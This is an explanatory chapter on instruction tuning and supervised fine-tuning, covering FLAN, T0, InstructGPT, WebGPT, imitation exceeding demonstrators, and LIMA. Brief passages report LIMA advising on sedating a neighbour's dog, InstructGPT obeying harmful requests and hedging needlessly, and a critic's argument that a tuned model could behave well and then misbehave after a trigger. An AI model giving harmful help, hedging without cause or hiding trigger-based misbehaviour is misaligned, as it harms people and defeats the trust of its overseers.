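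Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

The FLAN researchers tested whether the instructions were needed by training models on the same data without them. In one version, they added only the name of the task and dataset to each input. In another, they added nothing to the input.

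| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Average over four held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 55.2 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 47.0 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 46.6 |
| Input alone | Instruction | 37.3 |

The team concluded that training with instructions is crucial. The 18-point gap between the first and last rows probably overstates their importance, because the model in the last row was tested with instruction templates but not trained on them. The second row avoids that mismatch and is still 8 points below the first, but the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives little indication of the task. Later researchers got models to follow instructions by training them on responses alone, so instructions in the training data can't be strictly necessary.

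### T0: the same effect in a smaller model

A month after FLAN, a large open collaboration published T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). They trained it on a similar mixture of datasets and held out four kinds of task, including inference. They used one main model for all four tests, whereas Google had trained a separate model for each. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at a sixteenth of its size. This result is stricter than FLAN's headline count because it uses the median over all prompts rather than the best one. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved, although FLAN's method had made an 8-billion-parameter model worse.

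Webson and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is pretraining. T0 is based on T5, a model with one part that processes the prompt and another that writes the answer. T5 first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, then had a shorter period of next-token training. LaMDA-PT learned only to predict the next token.

The second is the variety of the prompts. Thirty-six contributors wrote them and were encouraged to be creative. One prompt is written in the voice of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions are the same and can be merged. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, whereas extra templates had barely helped FLAN.

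Webson and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. But T0 shows that the size threshold in the FLAN experiments depended on FLAN's particular recipe.

### Do the models use the instruction?

FLAN failed at some very simple instructions, although good scores on new tasks suggest that a model has learned to carry out instructions. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when the team asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question. Webson and colleagues took no position on why their prompts worked. A model might improve just by learning what answers look like, such as to pick one label from a list and then stop.

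Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. Each prompt contained a written definition of the task and one or two worked examples, and the researchers changed these one at a time.

They first stripped each task definition down to its list of allowed answers. In one task, the model sees a story with two possible middle sentences and must pick the one that makes the story implausible. The task's definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with no fixed list of answers, they deleted the definition entirely. Models trained and tested with the stripped definitions scored almost as well as models given the full ones.

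In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but gave the model worked examples during training whose answers were in the right format but wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to the results on correct prompts. At 200 items, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Before tuning, 27 per cent of the model's answers to classification questions were permitted labels, and 12.8 per cent were correct. After training on one item per task, 97 per cent were permitted labels and 43 per cent were correct. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6 per cent, so this training had taught the model little beyond the list of possible answers. With 200 items per task, the model scored 52 per cent, about nine points better than guessing.

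The result for stripped definitions also held for LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training of LLaMA | Classification, % correct | Generation, overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Full definitions | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Stripped definitions | 56.6 | 45.8 |

With stripped definitions, the models kept about 95 per cent of the gain on classification and 91 per cent on generation. The prompts still contained a correct worked example, which makes this less surprising. A model that has seen a similar analogy solved can complete "Soda : can. Water : ?" without a definition. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples into the test prompts, all their T5 models did worse, with the largest losses on such analogies. The models were therefore using the prompt to work out the task, even though they could do without the definition.

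The worked examples also help explain why these results differ from FLAN's. The FLAN model trained on bare inputs had no examples and was tested on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Kung and Peng accept that definitions help, but only by showing the model which answers are possible. This explanation fits their classification tasks well but fits translation less well, because translation has no list of labels to learn and bare inputs still cut FLAN's score there from 30.7 to 15.0.

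Their experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and their main models were trained on research datasets, not people's everyday requests. They ran one check on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on varied requests. Stripping the definitions at test time reduced its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on generation, but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification, so Alpaca evidently used the definitions when generating text. After further training on the research tasks, with either full or stripped definitions, the difference shrank to about three points again, because a model learns to rely on definitions only as far as its training data make them useful.

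### Sensitivity to wording

A model that understands an instruction should do equally well when someone rewords it, but GPT-3 did not. Webson and colleagues gave it ten prompts for one yes-or-no inference test. It scored 58.8 per cent with the published prompt and a median of 53 per cent with the other nine, which is close to guessing.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how SFT on one task changes a model's sensitivity to the wording of its instruction. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 query-passage pairs, always with the same instruction, then tested them with ten paraphrases not used in training. Each paraphrase was scored between 0 and 1 for how well the model ranked search results when given it, and sensitivity was the standard deviation of the ten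 scores. Choi repeated the training with a brief instruction and with a detailed one.

| Model size (parameters) | Sensitivity before SFT | After SFT with the brief instruction | After SFT with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before SFT, the smallest model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the paraphrase. After training with the brief instruction, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, so the worst wording did slightly better than the best had before. At 8 billion parameters, neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is, and it had the same sign in all three repetitions. A Gemma model of similar size showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable. A Mistral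 model showed no such pattern.

Low sensitivity doesn't show that a model follows instructions well, since a model that ignored the instruction would have a sensitivity of zero. After training on 10,000 examples of one task, a model may recognise the task just from a query next to a passage. Choi mentions specialisation in the task as one possible cause of the low sensitivity, but did not investigate the cause. The models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the study can't settle Kung and Peng's question of whether a base model learns to use instructions when it trains on many tasks.

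The scoring method can also change the result. On a second task, judging products against shopping queries, the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 when Choi scored its written answers. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Invalid answers can't explain the discrepancy, because more than 99 per cent of the written answers were valid labels. The differences are small, though, and Choi gives no confidence intervals.

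FLAN's 2021 scores are now only of historical interest, because they come from short-answer tests with one correct response and from a comparison with a model that is long out of date. Developers have since moved to conversational demonstrations and open-ended requests, which need different tests. A language model can judge the answers, as for Nemotron-Cascade 2, or software can check whether they follow an instruction such as a word limit. A word limit is also a better test of whether a model uses the instruction, because a model that ignores the limit will often break it, while one that ignores a classification question can still score 42.6 per cent by guessing.

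## InstructGPT: training on answers written by people

FLAN learned from research datasets, but people seldom ask language models for anything like the tasks in them. When OpenAI's contractors sorted customers' requests to its models, about 57 per cent asked for writing or ideas, and only about 18 per cent asked for classification or the answer to a question. Few research datasets contain good responses to requests for writing or ideas. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. They then trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several answers people will prefer, and used its predictions as the score in RL. They called the final model InstructGPT.

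### The writers and their brief

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers asked them to flag sensitive texts and rank answers by quality, looking for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers looked for an average mark of about 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

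The contractors got training, written instructions and a chat room where the researchers answered questions. They had to work out what the user wanted, skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and consider whether an answer might be false or harmful. When these aims conflicted, they were to put helpfulness first. For the final tests, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the standard for judging the model differed from the one the contractors had followed when writing its demonstrations.

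People rarely gave instructions to a model that didn't follow them, so the contractors invented the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained an early model on demonstrations written for these prompts and released it in 2021. The company then collected more prompts from people who tried the model on a test page, which warned them that their prompts could be used for training.

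The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. The researchers made several demonstrations from one instruction by changing the worked examples in the prompt, so not all of the demonstrations were written separately. The answers were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens of answers, including those set aside for validation, or roughly as much text as five novels. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on the training set took about 1/740 of the compute used to pretrain it.

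### When to stop training

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 epochs. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too exactly to do well on others. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving with further training, so the researchers used the reward model to choose the final version.

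A likely reason is that the held-out loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one contractor's exact words. After many epochs, the model assigns very high probability to its own phrasing, so its loss is large wherever the contractor phrased something differently, even if its own answer is just as good. GPT-2's loss on human-written text was also a poor measure of the quality of the text it generated.

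This method of stopping means that the SFT model was shaped by people's comparisons as well as by imitation. Its training loss came from the demonstrations, but it was selected using a reward model trained on those comparisons.

### How the SFT model ranked

The contractors liked plain GPT-3 least on requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, the SFT model better still, and the models trained with RL best. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prompt, and the one used was the one that scored highest with the reward model. The table gives results for models with 175 billion parameters.

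| Model | Compared with | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data | SFT model | 30% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | SFT model | 27% |

InstructGPT beat the prompted model and the SFT model by almost the same margin. This suggests that, at this size, SFT added fairly little to a good prompt and RL added much more. SFT did save users from having to write the prompt.

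That comparison is partly unfair to SFT, because about 89 per cent of the SFT prompts came from contractors, while the test prompts came from customers. The reward model was trained mostly on customers' prompts, and the RL stage used nothing else. People also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts for the reward model, so the RL model benefited from more human judgement as well as more relevant prompts. RL also started from a different model than the SFT model in the table, one fine-tuned separately for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in.

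The models in the FLAN and T0 rows were each trained on about a million examples, while the SFT model was trained on fewer than 13,000. On requests from OpenAI's customers, a small set of relevant demonstrations worked better than a very large set of research tasks. But the test favoured the SFT model, because people from the same group as the judges wrote its demonstrations.

### WebGPT: copying people's actions

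OpenAI had used a similar sequence of methods a few months earlier for WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser that both people and models could operate. At each step, the model received the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It then produced a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the quoted passages.

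GPT-3 could already read a page and write a paragraph, but it had never seen these browser commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore recorded people using the browser and collected 6,209 demonstrations, 92 per cent of them for questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours. The demonstrations and comparisons came from 56 contractors, and the five most active supplied about half of the total.

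The behaviour-cloning model learned to predict the next command or answer from these recordings. As with InstructGPT, the reward-model score usually kept improving after the held-out loss had reached its minimum. The team closed much of the gap it had first seen between cloning and RL by carefully choosing the number of epochs and how randomly the model sampled. Without this tuning, the comparison would have overstated the advantage of RL.

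RL still helped a little, with people preferring the RL model's answers to the clone's 58 per cent of the time. It helped more to generate 64 answers to each question with the clone and use the reward model to choose one. People preferred these chosen answers to the clone's ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time, and to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time.

Nakano and colleagues compared the demonstrators only with versions that had such a selection step, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the plain clone. Converting each preference rate p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], gives the chosen answers an advantage of 0.75 over the clone and 0.24 over the demonstrators. The clone therefore trails the demonstrators by 0.51, which means its answers would be preferred about 37 per cent of the time. This assumes that preferences add up consistently across pairs of competitors, as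 chess ratings do.

The team also found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward-model score by about 0.13 on the same scale. If that trend continued, the cloned model would need about four more doublings, to nearly 100,000 demonstrations, to match its demonstrators. This crude estimate shows why choosing among 64 answers was attractive.

### Can an imitator surpass its demonstrators?

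Nakano and colleagues did not expect a model trained only by imitation to win more than half of its comparisons with the demonstrators, although they allowed that it might if it was less noisy than they were. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues formalised both ideas in *Transcendence* (2024).

Suppose that k people answer the same kinds of prompt equally often, and that person i gives response y to prompt x with probability fᵢ(y | x). With unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities, the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces their average:

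f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k.

Now give every response a score, and let R be the expected score. Since R is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the highest R(fᵢ).

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the model does no better than the best demonstrator, and does worse if the others are weaker.

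This proof assumes that the model samples from the exact probabilities it learned. Developers can change those probabilities by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software usually divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always picks the most probable option.

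The two hypothetical cases below involve a chess position with one good move, which the players in the training data find 40 per cent of the time. In the first case, their mistakes are spread evenly over three bad moves, at 20 per cent each. In the second, the mistakes are all the same bad move, at 60 per cent.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move, mistakes spread out | Chance of the good move, mistakes shared |
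|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among the demonstrators. In the first case, the good move wins, although no player finds it even half the time. In the second case, the shared mistake wins. A low temperature can also remove a single demonstrator's slips if they are random.

### Weak chess players and a stronger model

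Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They used behaviour cloning, training each model from scratch to predict the next token. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received each game as a string of characters, with no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings.

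Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The ratings are on a common scale and do not come from matches against those players.

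To see where the gain came from, the team examined 100 games by the weakest-trained model. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player usually plays reasonably but blunders at an important moment, while other players in the data avoid that particular blunder.

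The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was too uniform. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes, because the 1,500 player lacks some of the stronger player's ideas. The moves in the stronger players' games were indeed less varied, in positions common enough to measure. Another possible explanation is that a small network that is never shown the board can't play much above 1,500, whatever games it is trained on.

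The experiment shows that the ceiling does not always hold, but Zhang and colleagues stress that it involves only removing errors. The experiment does not show a model reaching a solution that no human expert could have found.

It also depends on chess having few legal moves and a clear measure of success. An essay has no single best next word, and choosing the most probable word at each step may not lead to the answer most people would choose. GPT-2 accumulated more error when it always took the most probable token than when it sampled. After tests with human judges, Nakano and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.8, much higher than the near-zero setting that worked for chess.

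### When different people know different things

The ceiling proof also assumes that everybody answers the same prompts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers people who write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer might be right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 10 per cent, while a cryptographer has the reverse record. Each scores 50 per cent on a test that covers both subjects equally. If each writes nine-tenths of the training answers in their own field and the other person writes the rest, a model that copies those answers is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time in both fields. The model therefore outscores both people on the test, even at a temperature of 1.

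Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling in this way from two demonstrators does better than both only if each tends to supply more of the data on the subjects they are better at than the other. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often on both subjects, the model would fall back to 50 per cent.

They also tested the voting effect outside chess by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each of 100 simulated writers had only a fifth of the facts right and made errors independently of the others. With the temperature at zero, the model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly. The result depends heavily on this independence, and Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions. They also raise the possibility that a model could combine two people's knowledge to answer a question that neither could answer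 alone.

It is therefore reasonable to expect the ceiling when a model learns from a small group of people who do similar work to the same brief, as in WebGPT, but less plausible when it learns from a large and varied population. A developer who wants a model to outperform its demonstrators can look for varied demonstrators, or do as OpenAI did and add a way of telling good answers from bad.

### What human writers do now

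Developers now use more demonstrations than people could write. Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) trained on more than 25 million, most of them written by other models. Even at one minute each, they would take people over 400,000 hours to write. Models have also taken over the kind of work that WebGPT's contractors did. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes SFT as the stage that teaches form, and its material on building a web agent includes a chapter on turning recordings of Claude, Anthropic's model, into training data.

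The case for paying people to write answers is now strongest for tasks that no available model does well enough to copy, and for developers who want to set their own standard of a good answer. Much of the human work behind language models takes other forms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes people who label data, rank models' answers and look for harmful behaviour before release. It also includes people whose web pages were used in pretraining, often without their knowledge. If pretraining is seen as behaviour cloning, the people who wrote those pages are the largest group of demonstrators.

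### Whose habits the model copies

Of the nineteen InstructGPT contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree. Even within this group, two people comparing the same answers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time.

The contractors' answers also reflected the influence of OpenAI's researchers, who chose contractors partly for agreeing with them, wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. Customers supplied many of the prompts, and the waiting list for access had begun with OpenAI employees, which biased the group of customers towards the company's networks. Ziems and colleagues make the same point about data work in general, where managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply.

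Instructions to contractors can shape how the model answers. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. These contractors were comparing answers, but people writing demonstrations under the same instruction would presumably hedge too. The decision to put helpfulness first also had a drawback, because InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm.

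Nakano and colleagues asked the plain behaviour-cloned version of WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty of the answers contained the word "America" or "American", while only four focused on another named culture. The team lists pretraining, search results, the contractors and the researchers as possible sources of this bias, and the test can't separate them. A lower temperature would probably have made the answers even more uniform. Taking the most common answer helps in chess, where a rare move is often a blunder, but for weddings it removes valid descriptions that are less common in the data.

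## LIMA: a thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

OpenAI's contractors answered nearly 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and the model still improved a good deal with RL. A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta and three universities, used only 1,000 demonstrations and no RL. In *LIMA* (Less Is More for Alignment), they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, with the ordinary SFT loss. "Alignment" here means getting a model to respond as its users want. In 43 per cent of comparisons, people rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better. The team concluded that a model learns almost everything during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a format. Researchers have argued about this claim ever since, partly because its terms are vague.

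### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, but responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took most of their examples from websites where people answer questions or write stories on request.

| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
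| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, stories written to a prompt | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of research tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Much of the work on LIMA's dataset was filtering. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, as well as any that used the first person or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand, because jokes often get more votes there than serious replies. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were in some way toxic or malicious, and for these they wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation.

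LIMA had a thirteenth as many prompts as InstructGPT but about as much text to imitate. Multiplying LIMA's response lengths by the counts gives about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow. InstructGPT's much shorter answers came to about 620,000.

As with InstructGPT, the answers kept improving while the loss on held-out examples rose. The researchers therefore judged the answers to 50 extra prompts themselves and picked a version between the fifth and tenth epochs. With 32 examples per update, that version had received only about 160 to 310 updates.

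### How people rated the answers

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. For each prompt, they saw two answers and said which was significantly better, or that neither was.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
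| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative, because the team fine-tuned both models from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, yet people preferred LIMA twice as often as Alpaca. The other models differ from LIMA in both pretraining and later training, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of the small dataset.

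The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent, and only six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, four answers failed. LIMA was less reliable on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80 per cent of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one case, it gave advice on sedating a neighbour's dog.

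### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering raised the average grade by half a point. Training on filtered Stack Exchange examples also led to higher grades than training on the same number from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. But increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples by up to sixteen times made no difference.

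The first result may be partly due to style, since the filters removed answers for their length and wording as well as for their low scores. ChatGPT's instructions also reserved the top grade for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so an answer could gain a point through its layout alone. The researchers acknowledge that the two websites may differ in ways other than variety. The wikiHow responses, for example, are more than three times as long.

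Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had a single prompt and a single response, yet the model could hold a limited conversation. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and twenty adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained a new version from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In an earlier experiment, adding six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings, similarly enabled the model to write a marketing plan to a given outline, although the data contained no marketing plans.

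The test used only ten conversations, but the change in failures is too large to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model must have learned to converse in pretraining, because 30 dialogues are too few to have taught it.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the manner of a textbook, a forum joke or a helpful expert, and on this view tuning teaches it to respond like the expert. Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

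The LIMA experiment tests the corollary, but its result could not settle the hypothesis either way. A small dataset could teach a model something new if it is simple, and a model might need many examples before it reliably used an ability it already had from pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether training makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely, or adds to what it can reach. SFT can do either, depending partly on how good the demonstrations are. The corollary is also hard to refute because the LIMA team never specified how good a "sufficiently" tuned model must be.

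### Do the ratings measure ability?

In the LessWrong forum post *MetaAI*, a critic points out that the LIMA team reported no results on standard tests of ability, such as exam questions or programming problems. The critic also objects to counting ties in LIMA's favour. Assuming that preferences follow a normal distribution, the critic estimates that people forced to choose would prefer LIMA to GPT-4 in 29 per cent of cases. Leaving out the ties gives 24 per cent.

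In the discussion under *MetaAI*, one reader defended human ratings because benchmark questions may leak into training data and are often badly designed. Another said that this kind of tuning rarely improves scores on tests of general knowledge. If that is right, the lack of benchmark results matters less for the hypothesis than for LIMA's reputation as a rival to GPT-4, because a model that learned only a format from tuning should score about the same on such tests as before.

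The critic also makes a theoretical argument. Base models have learned to imitate all kinds of writers, including dishonest and harmful ones, and a dishonest writer could give a thousand good answers and still misbehave after some later trigger. Fine-tuning on those answers therefore can't rule out such behaviour. In reply to a comment, the critic says that this is an argument against the corollary, but believes that if the corollary is false, the hypothesis is too. That doesn't follow, because selecting a safe format might take more than a thousand examples. LIMA's responses to malicious prompts give the argument some support, but the team didn't test the other models on the same prompts, so the small dataset may not be the cause.

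In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the standard benchmarks that LIMA lacked. They tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on LIMA's examples or on sets of 56,000 to 59,000 questions with mostly short answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the models tuned on LIMA's examples, but those models did worse on the benchmarks. Tuning on 1,000 random examples from the larger sets could match the benchmark results of a full set, but the resulting models did poorly with the judge. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind worked well on both measures. These results are consistent with the corollary that a small dataset can be enough, as long as it resembles the questions the model will face.

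Ratings and ability can diverge much further than that. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or SubQA, a set of factual questions that take two steps to answer. They measured accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between the models' answers using the LIMA team's instructions to judges.

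| Test | Correct after LIMA's examples | Correct after task examples | Judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model | Judge preferred the task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other. The demonstrations for GSM8K are terse and use special marks to separate the steps, which may have put the judge off. On SubQA the judge favoured the more accurate model, so preference ratings sometimes reflect differences in ability. But the mathematics result means that LIMA's ratings are poor evidence of how well it reasons. This weakens the experimental support for the hypothesis but doesn't contradict either part of it.

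### More examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of task examples, starting from 100. They found that the score P, in per cent, rose with the number of examples D according to a power law:

P = aD^(1/b).

Here a sets the overall level of the curve, and a larger b makes the curve flatter. For Llama-3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095. The table applies the formula to each task for the same model. Conifer and Dolly are both sets of instruction-following demonstrations, but only Conifer's prompts contain constraints like those in the test.

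| Task | a | b | Predicted score, 100 examples | Predicted score, 1,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Two-step questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |

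The prediction for mathematics is close to the 46.5 per cent the team measured with 1,000 examples. For two-step questions it is about eight points too low, perhaps because that test has only 100 questions. Such a curve must also stop holding eventually, because in mathematics it would pass 100 per cent at about 280,000 examples.

These results contradict the corollary if "sufficiently" means that performance stops improving. Raghavendra and colleagues read it that way, taking the hypothesis to imply that a few examples can saturate a model's performance, but Zhou and colleagues didn't claim that. The same curves support a weaker reading fairly well, since the first 1,000 mathematics examples take the predicted score to 48 and the remaining 6,500 add only about 14 points.

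The team's error analysis counts against the second part of the hypothesis. They had GPT-4o check each wrong answer separately for mistakes in format and reasoning, and in mathematics also for mistakes in arithmetic. Format errors fell quickly with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, whereas reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew. If tuning taught only formats, the gains should have stopped when format errors levelled off.

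It provides much less evidence about the first part. A model that reasons better after 7,500 examples may have acquired a new ability or may be using an existing one more consistently, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Their statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the total number of mistakes in mathematics followed format errors (r² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit) nearly as closely as it followed reasoning errors (0.98).

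They tested knowledge more directly with 100 news events from after Llama-3's training data ended. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most streams on Spotify in 2023, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. The table gives the percentage of two-step questions that the base model and a version trained on SubQA-style reasoning answered correctly.

| Model | No information about the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
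|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Trained to reason in steps | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly gave both models some knowledge that was missing from pretraining, although a hundred new facts would still be consistent with the claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. The researchers also conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The fine-tuning results give this little support, because the reasoning model's lead only grew from 15 points to 18. Its lead was 37 points when the prompt included the event, which suggests that it had become better at using a fact, but not necessarily at learning one.

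Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* keeps most of the first part of the hypothesis but rejects the word "superficial". It compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team, which improves the same car throughout a season. Better post-training raised the average score of one open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 on its developers' tests, with most of its pretraining unchanged. On this view, the gains come from behaviour already latent in the base model, but bringing it out takes a lot of work. A few thousand examples can improve chat ratings without improving harder abilities, and the article gives about a million prompts as a rough industry norm for instruction tuning. It also concedes that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new to a model. Lambert, in lecture slides for a course that accompanies RLHF Book, treats the hypothesis as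 the strong version of the view that post-training is "just style", and rejects it given how far post-training has come.

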